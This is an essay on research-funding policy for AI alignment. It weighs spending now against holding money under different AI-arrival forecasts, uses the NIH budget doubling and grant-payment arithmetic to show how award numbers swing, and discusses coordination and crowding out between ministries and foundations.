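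For a single three-year wait, the disagreement changes the department's break-even multiplier only moderately. Ord's interval implies a *q* of about 0.1, which gives a multiplier of 2.3. The top of Erdil's range, 0.2, gives 2.5, and the lower limit of Kokotajlo's view, 0.5, gives 3.6. Weighting the three views equally gives a *q* of 0.27 and a multiplier of about 2.7. On every one of these views, someone who expects later money to be twice as productive should lean towards spending now, and someone who expects it to be five times as productive should lean towards holding.

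Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found something similar with the larger model. A funder who was nearly certain of a 2039 median and then learned it was really 2027 could increase the plan's value by 35 to 40 per cent by changing it. The opposite correction would increase it by about 20 per cent. But moving from 40 to 60 per cent confidence in the early date made almost no difference. So a ministry should avoid being certain about when AI will arrive, particularly that it will arrive late, but has little reason to rewrite its budget after every new forecast.

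### A five-year schedule

To extend this reasoning to several years, the ministry multiplies three numbers for each year: the chance that the arrival date doesn't come that year, the chance that held money survives the year, and the growth factor for what a pound of research money buys. Spending should rise from year to year if the product is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. When research rises with the square root of spending, each year's budget should equal the previous year's multiplied by the square of the product.

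Suppose a ministry has £30 million to spend from 2027 to 2031, and a pound becomes 26 per cent more productive each year, so its productivity doubles in three years.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Yearly chance of losing held money | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3% | £2.8m | £3.9m | £5.4m | £7.5m | £10.4m |
| 11% | 11% | £6.0m | £6.0m | £6.0m | £6.0m | £6.0m |
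| 20% | 20% | £11.9m | £7.7m | £5.0m | £3.3m | £2.1m |

The first row roughly matches Ord's view of arrival and the American reserves in the decade after 2004. The last row roughly matches Kokotajlo's view and the rate at which NSF withheld money in 2026. In the middle row the three factors almost cancel, so the ministry can spend evenly. That result depends heavily on the assumed growth in productivity. If waiting brings no gain, spending in the middle row starts at £12.4 million and falls to £1.9 million.

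These figures leave out *g*, so money for supervisors should come earlier than the table shows. They also leave out how much money the field can use well in a year. If the field can use only £8 million well in 2027, the ministry in the last row should move the other £3.9 million to 2028, or sign agreements in 2027 that pay out later.

The ministry should redo the calculation every year, because each year without arrival is evidence that the yearly chance is low. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in a 20 per cent yearly chance of arrival and a 3.5 per cent one. After four years without arrival, its confidence in the 20 per cent estimate should fall from 50 to about 32 per cent, even if it learns nothing else. The yearly chance it should plan on then drops from nearly 12 per cent to about 9, which slightly strengthens the case for work that takes a long time to produce results.

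## Setting the rate of growth and the length of grants

Two programmes with the same yearly budget can make very different numbers of new grants, because some of each year's money goes to grants made in earlier years. A ministry with a spending schedule still has to decide how fast the programme should grow, how long each grant should last, and whether to pay for it year by year or all at once. If it chooses badly, it can draw people into alignment research and then have little money to fund them, even without a budget cut.

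### The doubling of the NIH budget

American medical research went through something like this after 1998. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) describes how Congress raised the NIH budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After general inflation, the budget rose 76 per cent in those five years, compared with 40 per cent in the decade before. Growth then slowed to 3 per cent in 2004 and stopped by 2006, and by 2007 inflation had reduced the budget's real value by 6.6 per cent. *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (Sekar and Angert, 2026) estimates that the 2026 budget still buys 10.3 per cent less research than the 2003 budget did.

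These are the figures for new proposals to NIH's standard grant, the R01, which pays for an independent laboratory:

| Year | New proposals | Awards | Success rate | Average submissions per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 1.6 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 1.7 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 2.0 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 2.1 |

The success rate hardly moved during the doubling, because researchers sent in more proposals as the money grew. Between 2003 and 2006, awards fell by 20 per cent and proposals rose by another 18 per cent. Without those extra proposals, the success rate in 2006 would have been 19.3 per cent, so they account for more than a third of the fall in the success rate.

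People applied more often as their chances got worse. Freeman and Van Reenen's explanation is that the head of a laboratory needs at least one grant to keep it open, and so submits a second proposal when the first looks less likely to succeed. Berg, who directed one of the NIH institutes until 2011, also shows in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that applications grew fastest just after the doubling ended. A funder that stops growing should therefore expect its reviewers to have more proposals to read.

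Larger grants don't solve this. The National Science Foundation tried them, hoping that researchers would spend less time writing proposals. Between 1997 and 2006 its average award grew by 72 per cent and the number of awards by 13 per cent. But proposals rose by 58 per cent, and the success rate fell from 30 to 21 per cent.

Much of the harm from the slowdown fell on postdocs, researchers with doctorates in temporary posts. Laboratories hired many more of them during the doubling, while the number of principal investigators, who lead the laboratories, barely changed. When the money stopped growing, the people who had trained during the boom were competing for about as many independent posts as before, or fewer. This problem began before the doubling. The ratio of postdocs to tenured staff in the life sciences had already risen from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999.

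It is hard to show that the doubling produced much more science. The number of American biomedical papers grew steadily after 1999, as it had before. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compared surveys of biomedical postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003. Postdocs were staying longer in their posts, but the average number of papers each published did not change significantly. Permanent residents from abroad did publish more, but American citizens stayed longer without publishing more.

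This evidence does not show what would have happened without the doubling, and an average per postdoc leaves out the work of the additional postdocs. But it gives little reason to expect twice the money to produce twice the research. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects "mixed, at best" and recommends slower, sustained increases, with some of the money spent on trials of different ways to award grants.

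### Why fast growth costs more

Freeman and Van Reenen borrow their argument for gradual growth from the economics of investment. A field that grows quickly needs far more entrants while it is growing than after it reaches its target, so hiring falls steeply even if the field stays at its new size. Suppose a field of 600 loses 10 per cent of its people each year and wants to reach 1,200. If it grows in three equal annual steps, it needs 300 entrants in the third year and only 120 in the fourth. If it takes ten years, it needs 174 entrants in the tenth year and 120 in the eleventh.

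The second part of the argument concerns adjustment costs, which are the costs of the change itself, such as recruiting, training, moving and disrupting work already under way. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that these costs rise faster than the size of the change, so that opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. Economists often use a quadratic formula, in which doubling the change quadruples the cost.

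Suppose that hiring *n* researchers in a year causes disruption that costs £1,000 × *n*², excluding salaries. Hiring 60 researchers in one year would then cause £3.6 million of disruption, while hiring 15 a year for four years would cause £0.9 million in total.

But the faster plan also provides 240 researcher-years of work over the four years, compared with 150 under the slower plan. The additional disruption therefore costs £30,000 for each extra researcher-year. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, this adds 20 per cent, which a ministry in a hurry might accept. If the disruption were five times as expensive, it would add 100 per cent, and the ministry would probably want to slow down. The £1,000 figure is invented, and a ministry should replace it with an estimate based on its own records of recruitment fees, unfilled posts and time that existing staff lose to training.

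Adjustment costs alone are therefore a rather weak reason for an alignment funder to grow slowly. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their argument published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Freeman and Van Reenen themselves accept that sharp increases are sometimes better, and say the bigger problem comes when the increase ends.

### How old grants use up new money

Some of the trouble at the end of a boom is simple arithmetic, which Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, set out. NIH has usually promised a grant for about four years but paid for it one year at a time. Each year it pays for the grants it made in the previous three years, and only the rest is available for new ones:

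money for new grants = this year's budget − payments due on grants from the last three years

With a steady budget of $10 billion and equal payments, $7.5 billion goes to old grants and $2.5 billion to new ones. Larson and colleagues then raise the budget by 25 per cent for a single year:

| Year | Budget | Due on earlier grants | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $10bn | $7.5bn | $2.5bn |
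| 2000 | $12.5bn | $7.5bn | $5bn |
| 2001 | $10bn | $10bn | 0 |
| 2002 | $10bn | $7.5bn | $2.5bn |
| 2003 | $10bn | $7.5bn | $2.5bn |
| 2004 | $10bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| 2005 | $10bn | $10bn | 0 |

New awards double in the first year, because none of the extra money has to go to old grants. In the second year the budget is back to normal, but the larger group of grants is due its second payment, and no money is left for new ones. The pattern repeats every four years. Someone who finishes a doctorate in 2001 can't get a grant, although the budget is no lower than in 1999.

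In general, when a steady budget rises or falls by X per cent, the money for new grants rises or falls by X per cent times the average length of a grant in years. The US government was planning to cut research budgets by 7.8 per cent in January 2013, and Larson and colleagues calculated that this would leave 31.2 per cent less for new NIH grants.

In practice, agencies can soften the effect. In 1999 the NIH budget for research projects rose by 13 per cent and its money for new grants by 31 per cent, well short of four times the budget's growth. NIH also trimmed its continuing grants by 2.35 per cent in 2006 to pay for more new ones. A similar model by Berg predicts NIH success rates fairly well over several decades, but its forecasts of the number of awards are least accurate for 2000 to 2006. The model leaves out the large team projects, worth several million dollars each, that NIH started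 during the doubling. The rule is therefore better at predicting when new grants will become scarce than how scarce they will be.

Larson and colleagues tested two remedies on a budget that doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion in five years. The first is an S-shaped increase, with smaller steps at the start and end than in the middle. Their best version raised the budget from $10 billion to $11 billion, then to $13.5 billion, $16 billion, $18.5 billion and $20 billion. The second mixes three-, four- and five-year grants so that fewer payments fall due in the difficult years.

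| Method | Largest yearly rise in money for new grants | Largest yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, four-year grants | 80% | 31% |
| S-shaped increase, four-year grants | 42% | none |
| Equal steps, mixed lengths from the first year of growth | 80% | 2% |
| S-shaped increase and mixed lengths | 36% | none |
| Equal steps, mixed lengths from four years before | 23% | 1% |

The last method gives the smallest rise, but an agency would have to know about the doubling four years in advance.

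### An alignment fund that triples in four years

A hypothetical British alignment fund's budget grows in equal steps from £30 million to £90 million over four years, then stays flat. Every grant lasts three years and costs £150,000 a year, or £450,000 in total, which is the Alignment Project's average. The fund pays year by year and starts from a steady state.

| Year | Budget | Due on earlier grants | Left for new grants | New grants |
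|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £30m | £20m | £10m | 67 |
| 1 | £45m | £20m | £25m | 167 |
| 2 | £60m | £35m | £25m | 167 |
| 3 | £75m | £50m | £25m | 167 |
| 4 | £90m | £50m | £40m | 267 |
| 5 | £90m | £65m | £25m | 167 |

The budget rises by the same amount every year, but new awards jump by 150 per cent, stay flat for two years, jump again and then fall by more than a third. The fall comes in year five, when the budget is at its highest, and a minister who has just tripled the budget will find it hard to explain. If 1,000 teams apply in each of years four and five, the success rate drops from 27 to 17 per cent. If applications also rise by 18 per cent, as they did after the NIH doubling, the year-five rate is 14 per cent.

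An S-shaped increase removes the fall. With budgets of £40 million, £60 million, £80 million and £90 million, the fund makes 133 new grants in the first year and 200 in each later year. It spends the same £270 million over the four years and makes the same number of grants by the end of year five. The only disadvantage is that the fund spends £5 million less in the first year, which it makes up by the end of year three.

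A finance ministry may not offer such convenient amounts. If the budget grows in equal steps, the fund can get much the same result by spending less than its full allowance on three-year grants in the years of largest growth and putting the rest into computing or one-year projects that create no later commitments. Before it announces a round, the fund should fill in the table for at least three years after growth is due to stop, and add a row showing the effect of a budget cut. Once the budget is steady at £90 million, a 10 per cent cut would mean 30 per cent fewer new grants.

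### Paying for the whole grant at the start

A funder can avoid most of these swings by setting aside the full cost of each grant in the year it signs it. Old grants then make no claim on later budgets. The disadvantage is that a three-year grant uses three times as much of the first year's budget. For the same alignment fund, the three methods compare as follows:

| Year | New grants: equal steps, paid yearly | New grants: S-shaped increase, paid yearly | New grants: equal steps, full cost at the start |
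|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 133 | 56 |
| 2 | 167 | 200 | 111 |
| 3 | 167 | 200 | 167 |
| 4 | 267 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 167 | 200 | 200 |
| Still owed after year 5 | £90m | £90m | 0 |

Paying the full cost at the start means about 200 fewer grants over five years, but the fund owes nothing at the end. Either of the other options needs another £90 million from later budgets to finish the grants already under way.

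Whether a grant is paid year by year or all at the start matters if a government may cut the budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*, NIH has "no legal obligation" to pay for the later years of a grant that it funds year by year. But Berg puts the share of grants that got their next year's money at 98 to 99 per cent, and concludes that researchers gain little from having it all at the start. That conclusion was fair for the past, but it is weaker when the government wants to cut the agency.

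NIH began to change its method in 2025, and the results show how far awards can fall during the transition. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that money for research project grants rose by 3 per cent from 2024, but new and renewed awards fell by 20.5 per cent, from 10,265 to 8,161. Applications rose by 12.9 per cent, and the success rate fell from 18.5 to 13.0 per cent. NIH attributes the fall in awards partly to paying more grants in full.

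According to Berg's figures, the share of NIH's outside funding that went to later years of grants rose from 4.80 to 7.75 per cent, an increase of about $1 billion. At the average grant size in 2025, that would have paid for the first year of about 1,500 more grants. So the new method probably explains most of the missing 2,104 awards, although Berg's figures also cover other kinds of grant.

NIH was also facing unusual delays. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) quotes a former NIH official who saw awards she had signed stopped after the health department or the White House objected. These delays were one reason NIH changed how it paid grants. According to AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026), NIH used full payment in the last quarter of the fiscal year to commit large sums before the deadline. It more than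 doubled the money it awarded this way, from $960 million in 2024 to $2.2 billion.

NIH awards recovered in 2026. AAMC found that NIH made 15,680 competitive awards across all types of grant, only 2 per cent fewer than in 2024. It did so while still paying about 22 per cent of its new and renewed project grants in full, close to the 25 per cent of the year before. One reason is that grants paid in full in 2025 needed no more money in 2026. Berg had estimated that this would free enough money for about 600 awards, but that continuing to pay grants in full at the 2025 rate would mean about 970 fewer. The recovery was much larger than those estimates suggest, so full payment can't have been the only reason for the drop in awards in 2025.

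NIH success rates fell about as much for early-career applicants as for established ones in 2025. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the share who won funding fell from 26 to 19 per cent among early-career applicants and from 27 to 20 per cent among established ones. In 2026 NIH funded a record 1,648 early-career investigators, 25 per cent above the ten-year average, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026). An agency can evidently protect new researchers during a transition if it makes them a priority.

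The speed of the transition matters a great deal. Congress limited full payment in 2026 to the 2025 amount. AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding* reports that the administration wants to pay all new and renewed project grants in full in 2027. That would come on top of a $5 billion cut to the agency, which Congress has not approved, according to BioSpace's *Almost every new drug approved from 2010-24 had NIH backing*. Berg calculated that a 4 per cent budget increase in 2026 would have paid for the change without reducing the number of awards, and he suspects that the real purpose is to make NIH easier to break up. Whatever the motive, an agency with few commitments is easier to close, because fewer people are waiting for their next payment.

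A new alignment programme can set aside the full cost of each grant at the start much more easily than NIH can, because it has no old grants to pay for. It also has more to lose from paying year by year. If a programme with £30 million a year spends its whole first budget on the first year of 200 three-year grants, it will have nothing for new applicants in its second and third years. If it sets aside the full cost of each grant at the start, it can make 67 grants every year.

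American agencies can do this without paying out cash early, because the money stays in the Treasury until the researchers spend it. A British ministry may find it harder to get permission to do so. It can instead divide its first round equally between one-, two- and three-year grants, which leaves £10 million for new three-year grants in the second year and every year after.

### One-off money

In 2009 the US government gave NIH roughly $9 billion to spend over two fiscal years, as part of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a law meant to pull the economy out of recession. Larson and colleagues describe two uses of the money:

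| Use | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New competitive grants | 2,059 | $2.71bn | $1.3m |
| Proposals that NIH had been unable to afford | 4,497 | $1.73bn | $0.4m |

NIH awarded more than 80 per cent of the money for the second group in the first fiscal year, even though less than eight months of that year remained when the law passed. It could move so fast because the proposals already existed. An alignment funder could do the same if it had a ranked list of good proposals it had been forced to turn down.

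Larson and colleagues believed in 2012 that many universities and medical schools were suffering a severe shortage as the grants ran out, but they offered no measurements. Their arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose the alignment fund, steady at £90 million a year, received an extra £30 million for one year. If it spent it all on the first year of new three-year grants, it would make 400 new grants that year and none the next. If it instead set aside the full three-year cost of each grant, the £30 million would pay for 67 additional grants, and the fund could still make its usual 200 the following year.

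One-off money suits work that ends, such as a large experiment, a set of tests, a year of computing or a grant with its full cost set aside. It suits permanent posts badly unless someone has agreed to pay the salaries later, so budget holders should be wary of promises to build the field with two years of money.

Freeman and Van Reenen suggest saving a little of the money for the slowdown. Each grant would include an extra payment that the university must put into a stabilisation fund to support researchers when budgets stop growing. They admit nobody knows how well this would work. It would appeal to an alignment funder because the university holds the money, so a finance ministry can't simply take it back as it could a departmental reserve. At 2 per cent of a £90 million budget, the payments would come to £1.8 million a year.

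### What a short gap does to a research team

Even a funder with a steady budget can lose people by paying late. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied NIH grants that were eventually renewed. More than a fifth had a gap of over 30 days between the old money and the new. They linked the grants to university payments and tax records, then compared people in the laboratories with these gaps to people whose funding had continued without a break.

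In laboratories that depended on one R01, a funding gap raised a person's chance of no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent. For graduate students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of those who stopped working in the country seem to have left it for good, and most of those who left published less. People who stayed in American jobs earned 20 per cent less than colleagues whose funding was not interrupted. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that even a month without money is enough to make people leave.

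Laboratories with several R01s showed no effect. This makes the result more convincing, because any other problem at the interrupted laboratories would probably have affected those with several grants too. Alignment trainees may not lose pay in the same way, since AI companies pay well. But a trainee who takes a company job during a gap still leaves the project, and may end up working on capabilities.

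Preventing such gaps is cheap. With a budget of £90 million, the alignment fund has 200 grants ending each year. If all of them apply for renewal and a fifth of the decisions are late, 40 teams need help. Three months of support at the usual rate would cost £37,500 a team, or £1.5 million in total, less than 2 per cent of the budget. The fund could recover part of this by deducting it from the grants it renews. Deciding on renewals six months before the old grant ends would be better still, and would require little more than planning.

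Longer grants need fewer renewals and so leave fewer gaps in funding. They also make new awards more sensitive to changes in the budget, and they commit the funder to problems that may look unimportant in three years. For alignment, a sensible compromise is to fund people for three years or more and let them change projects, but to limit funding for tests of a particular model to one year.

### If AI may arrive very soon

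A funder who expects dangerous AI within two or three years can object that this caution suits medicine, where research continues for decades. If dangerous AI arrives that soon, nobody will face the slowdown in year five. Getting more research done in time would be worth some duplicated work, inflated salaries and disappointed postdocs.

This is a strong objection. If the alignment fund goes straight from £30 million to £90 million a year, it will have spent £180 million by the end of the second year, compared with £100 million on the S-shaped path. It could waste 44 per cent of its money and still buy as much useful research. That uses £80 million more public money, but a ministry that is short of time may not be able to use all its money later. Freeman and Van Reenen argue for favouring younger researchers partly because they have more years in which to use what they learn. The objection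 also defeats that argument, because if only three useful years remain, a researcher of 30 has no more time than one of 55.

However, even a funder with short timelines will quite likely have to deal with year five. If the yearly chance of arrival is 20 per cent, there is a 41 per cent chance that it hasn't happened by the end of year four. If the yearly chance is 3.5 per cent, that figure rises to 87 per cent. The objection is also much stronger against slow growth than against smooth growth, because smooth growth follows an S-shaped path that delays very little money.

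A ministry can jump to £90 million in one year and avoid most of the damage by mixing the lengths of its grants. It would have £70 million for new grants in the first year. If it gave all of that to three-year grants, it would have only £10 million for new grants in each of the next two years. If it instead put £20 million into one-year grants, £20 million into two-year grants and £30 million into three-year grants, it would have £30 million for new grants every year from then on. The shorter grants could pay for computing and urgent experiments, which need less of the supervision the field is short of.

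A funder who accepts waste for the sake of speed should still protect a few things:

- **The trainees it has recruited.** It should set aside their full pay when it hires them, because they are the first to go when money is late and the hardest to attract a second time.
- **Some money for new applicants every year.** A fund that commits everything in the first year can't respond when a new model fails in a way nobody had expected.
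- **The time of supervisors and reviewers.** More money can replace a wasted experiment, but it can't quickly replace a senior researcher who has left because of overwork.
- **Records of what failed.** If AI arrives later than the funder expects, these will keep the next round from paying for the same mistakes.

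## Dividing early and late spending between governments and foundations

A ministry's best schedule also depends on who else is paying. If a foundation would fund the same researchers next year, public money spent on them now may do little more than save the foundation money. If nobody else would fund them, a delay could mean losing them altogether. This matters more than usual in alignment because private funders are now much bigger than public programmes and are spending quickly.

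### What private funders are spending

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, nearly 28 times the Alignment Project's whole fund. In August alone it committed $352 million. Many of these grants run for several years, so yearly spending is lower than these totals. If the average grant lasts two and a half years, $1 billion of commitments pays for about $400 million of work a year.

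The foundation gives two main reasons for the increase. Its staff think that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, although they believe most of the work would be worth doing even if it arrives later. They also expect new donors and want organisations to be ready for the money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the staff argue that money received today is worth more to them than money received in two years.

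The second argument is more useful to a ministry because it holds for a wide range of arrival dates and fits the evidence that training supervisors takes years. It applies to salaries and new institutes but hardly at all to computing, which a research group can buy within weeks.

The new donors have made money from AI companies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the company has filed to go public, which would make it easier for founders and staff to sell shares and donate the proceeds. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, thinks that "an enormous influx" of money may soon come from these donors and from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving considers the amount and timing unclear. A ministry should be careful about counting on this money, because the pledges do not commit the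 founders to funding alignment and the shares could lose much of their value before anyone sells them.

### How foundations and governments differ

| | Foundations | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks, even for a very large grant | Up to ten weeks for a small grant, and five months for the Alignment Project's first round |
| Size | Larger in alignment at present | Much larger in science as a whole |
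| Holding money | Can invest it for years | Often lose it, or have to defend it every year |
| Failure | Have to explain it to a few donors | Have to explain it to auditors, legislators and the press |
| Accountability | Outsiders can criticise but not replace the people in charge | Voters, courts and published rules limit what officials can do |
| Independence from AI companies | Depends on where the donors' wealth comes from | Can refuse company money, but may need access to company models |

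Foundations can award money much faster than governments. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman will use it to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's awards 163 days after the project's first deadline.

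Some of that speed comes from searching less widely. A foundation can decide in 12 days whether to fund a mathematician whom everyone in the subject already knows. An open call takes longer partly because it brings in applicants the funder doesn't know, and a field that needs people from economics or complexity theory has to find such applicants.

In science as a whole, unlike in alignment, government spends more than philanthropy. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) estimates that philanthropy paid for $27.0 billion of research at American universities and non-profit institutions in 2024, or 21 per cent of the total. The federal government paid for $63.3 billion, about half. A ministry can't assume that foundations will always be the largest funders of alignment research, since a government that funded it like an ordinary branch of medicine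 could overtake them in one budget.

Foundations are better than governments at holding money. Hujber, writing for SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and innovation policy, notes that American endowments generally don't have to pay out more than 5 per cent a year, whatever their investments earn. This is why the break-even multiplier was 1.7 for an endowment and 2.8 for a department. A foundation's money is still not perfectly safe, as the collapse of Bankman-Fried's fortune showed.

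The Science Philanthropy Alliance (2025) also claims that philanthropy tolerates risk better than government does. The Alliance promotes philanthropy, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim looks right for alignment. Few ministers would put $160 million into an organisation that had just opened and whose founders warned that all of its research bets could fail. The drawback of this freedom is that a handful of people choose which approaches to alignment get most of the money, and no election or appeal can correct them if they choose badly.

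### When each funder waits for the other

Suppose a new institute would cost £10 million, and a ministry and a foundation each have £10 million. Both want the research and don't mind who pays for it. The institute's work is worth 16 units to each of them if it opens now, or 12 if it opens in two years. Every £1 million a funder keeps is worth 1 unit, because the funder can spend it on its next-best project. If both pay at the same time, they split the cost.

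The ministry's results are then:

| | Foundation pays now | Foundation waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry pays now | 16 + 5 = 21 | 16 + 0 = 16 |
| Ministry waits | 16 + 10 = 26 | 12 + 5 = 17 |

The ministry does better by waiting, whatever the foundation does. The foundation faces the same payoffs, so both wait and get 17 units each, although opening the institute at once would have given them 21 each. A signed agreement solves the problem if each side promises £5 million on condition that the other pays too. Neither side can then leave the other to pay for everything, so each chooses between 21 units if both pay and 17 if both wait.

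Crowdfunding has the same problem. *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs* (Damle and Gujar, 2024) describes earlier research in which contributors wait until the deadline to give unless the scheme rewards them for giving earlier. The paper also proves that contributors give as soon as they arrive when people's beliefs about a project's chances change in certain ways. Nobody has tested this mathematical result on government ministries.

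If the institute would be worth less than 11 units in two years, the ministry would rather pay the full £10 million now than share the cost later. The foundation can then keep its money and still get the research. So the funder that worries more about an early arrival date is likely to end up paying for the early work alone.

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell pointed out that a funder who shares a cause with others has to consider how its own spending schedule will change theirs. His *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2024) models two funders with fixed budgets who care about the same good but discount the future at different rates. A funder with a high discount rate is impatient, meaning it values a result much less for each year it has to wait.

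In the simplest outcome, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient one pays for everything afterwards. Even a slight difference in patience is enough to produce this split. The impatient funder has an advantage because it can spend faster than it otherwise would and rely on the patient one to cover later years.

Trammell's formulas show how large that advantage can be. Suppose each funder has £50 million, every doubling of yearly spending adds the same amount of value, and the impatient funder discounts at 20 per cent a year and the patient one at 5 per cent. The impatient funder's money would last 8 years if both had to fix their spending schedules at the start, but only 5.3 years if the patient funder can watch and respond. Total spending then drops by 53 per cent on the day the patient funder takes over, which would hurt alignment institutes that rely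 on this money.

At present the foundation is spending fast while the main British grant programme has stopped taking applications, although one might expect the government to be the impatient funder because it may lose whatever it saves. If Trammell's model fitted alignment exactly, a patient ministry with a small share of the total money should respond by saving all of it for later. Trammell finds that a legal minimum on yearly payouts can be almost as bad for such a funder as confiscation, and a one-year appropriation is about the strictest payout rule there is.

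That advice is much weaker here for two reasons. First, money buys the same good at any date in Trammell's model, whereas early alignment money also trains the people who will do the later research. Second, the patient funder in the model waits because the impatient one will run out of money, but if the new donors appear, plenty may be available in 2029 without the ministry's savings.

The model also has many other outcomes, including some that leave both funders better off. They depend on each funder expecting that, if it breaks the arrangement, the other will stop cooperating. In practice, a ministry and a foundation could exchange their planned budgets for the next four years and agree to give a year's notice before changing them.

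### Whether public grants displace private ones

If a foundation responds to a public grant by cutting its own, the ministry has bought less research than it thinks. Economists call this crowding out, and the opposite effect crowding in. Their estimates vary widely:

| Evidence | Change in private money for each extra $1 of public money |
|---|---|
| More than 8,000 American charities | down about $0.75 |
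| Canadian charities | down almost $1 |
| Average of experiments | down $0.64 |
| Average of studies that were not experiments | up $0.06 |
| Science fields at American universities | up about $0.04 from non-profits and $0.04 from industry |

The first two estimates come from *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019). Most of the fall in American donations happened because charities that won grants did less fundraising. The grants themselves may even have led donors to give more, perhaps because donors took them as a sign of quality. In Canada, individuals who gave directly did give more.

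Alignment groups get most of their money from large foundation grants, so individual donors are a poor comparison. Andreoni and Payne, in *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, found that part of the fall in donations after government grants came from other charities giving less. Those charities are closer to a foundation's position, which is a reason to worry that foundations may also give less when governments fund alignment research.

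The two averages come from *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review that combined the earlier estimates. About two-thirds of those estimates pointed to crowding out and one-third to crowding in, and each study's method strongly affected its result. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes there is little evidence of crowding out.

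Only the university figures are about research. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) followed 3,460 science fields at 266 American institutions from 2010 to 2014. When federal funding for a field rose by 1 per cent, non-profit funding rose by 0.411 per cent and industry funding by 0.468 per cent. Because the federal government paid for 63 per cent of the research in these fields, while non-profits and industry each paid for only 5 or 6 per cent, an extra federal dollar came with about four cents from each. Lanahan and colleagues don't claim that the federal money caused the increase, and their model failed one of its standard statistical checks. The safest reading is that public research money did not drive private funders away.

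The best comparison of winning and losing applicants comes from Britain, where Andreoni, Payne and Smith examined more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants of over £60,000 between 2002 and 2005. Panels sometimes funded a charity that had scored slightly lower than one they refused, which gave the researchers pairs of similar charities with different outcomes. The grants raised the winners' total income, most clearly for charities with incomes below £1 million a year, and the effect lasted beyond the year of the award. Applicants usually wanted money for a distinct new activity, so a ministry should expect less displacement when it funds a new team than when it adds to a laboratory's general budget.

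All these studies measure funding for a particular charity or university department, whereas a ministry cares about funding for the whole field. Suppose the ministry gives a laboratory £1 million and a foundation cuts its own grant there by £750,000. The field gains the full £1 million if the foundation gives that £750,000 to another alignment group, but only £250,000 if it spends the money on pandemics.

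Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint. A ministry therefore contributes more by bringing its own reviewers and finding its own applicants than by adding money to grants the foundation has already investigated. If the ministry funds the same groups, it can ask them to match part of the grant with new private money. Andreoni and Payne suggest this in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* as a way to keep charities fundraising. For a five-person team, though, the extra fundraising could easily take more research time than the grant pays for.

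Public money can also help a large project start. Andreoni explains that if no single donor can cover a project's fixed costs, every donor may refuse to give because each expects the others to refuse. Fundraisers avoid this by collecting about 30 per cent of the target from a few large donors before they announce the campaign, and a government grant can serve as one of these early gifts. For a £100 million alignment institute, £30 million of public money might be enough to attract the rest.

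### Three ways to divide the work

Traditionally, foundations start projects and governments expand the ones that work. A foundation can try ten ideas quickly and survive eight failures. A government can then support the two successes on a scale that private donors can't sustain, and its ministers can point to results when they ask for the money.

Leaving early spending to foundations and later spending to governments made more sense when alignment foundations were small. Coefficient Giving can now expand its own successful projects, so a government that plans only to follow may have little to fund until a project becomes very expensive. That could still happen with Resolution, which aimed to raise $100–150 million at first and to prepare to raise at least ten times more if its methods work. But a ministry that wants to take over a project in 2029 will inherit a research direction that someone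 else chose, and it has to declare its intention well before then because it will need a budget and people who can judge the research.

Alternatively, governments can pay for a steady base of posts, training and shared computing, while foundations keep a reserve for emergencies. This division suits their legal powers, because foundations can invest a reserve and release it in weeks, whereas a department may lose its reserve before it is needed.

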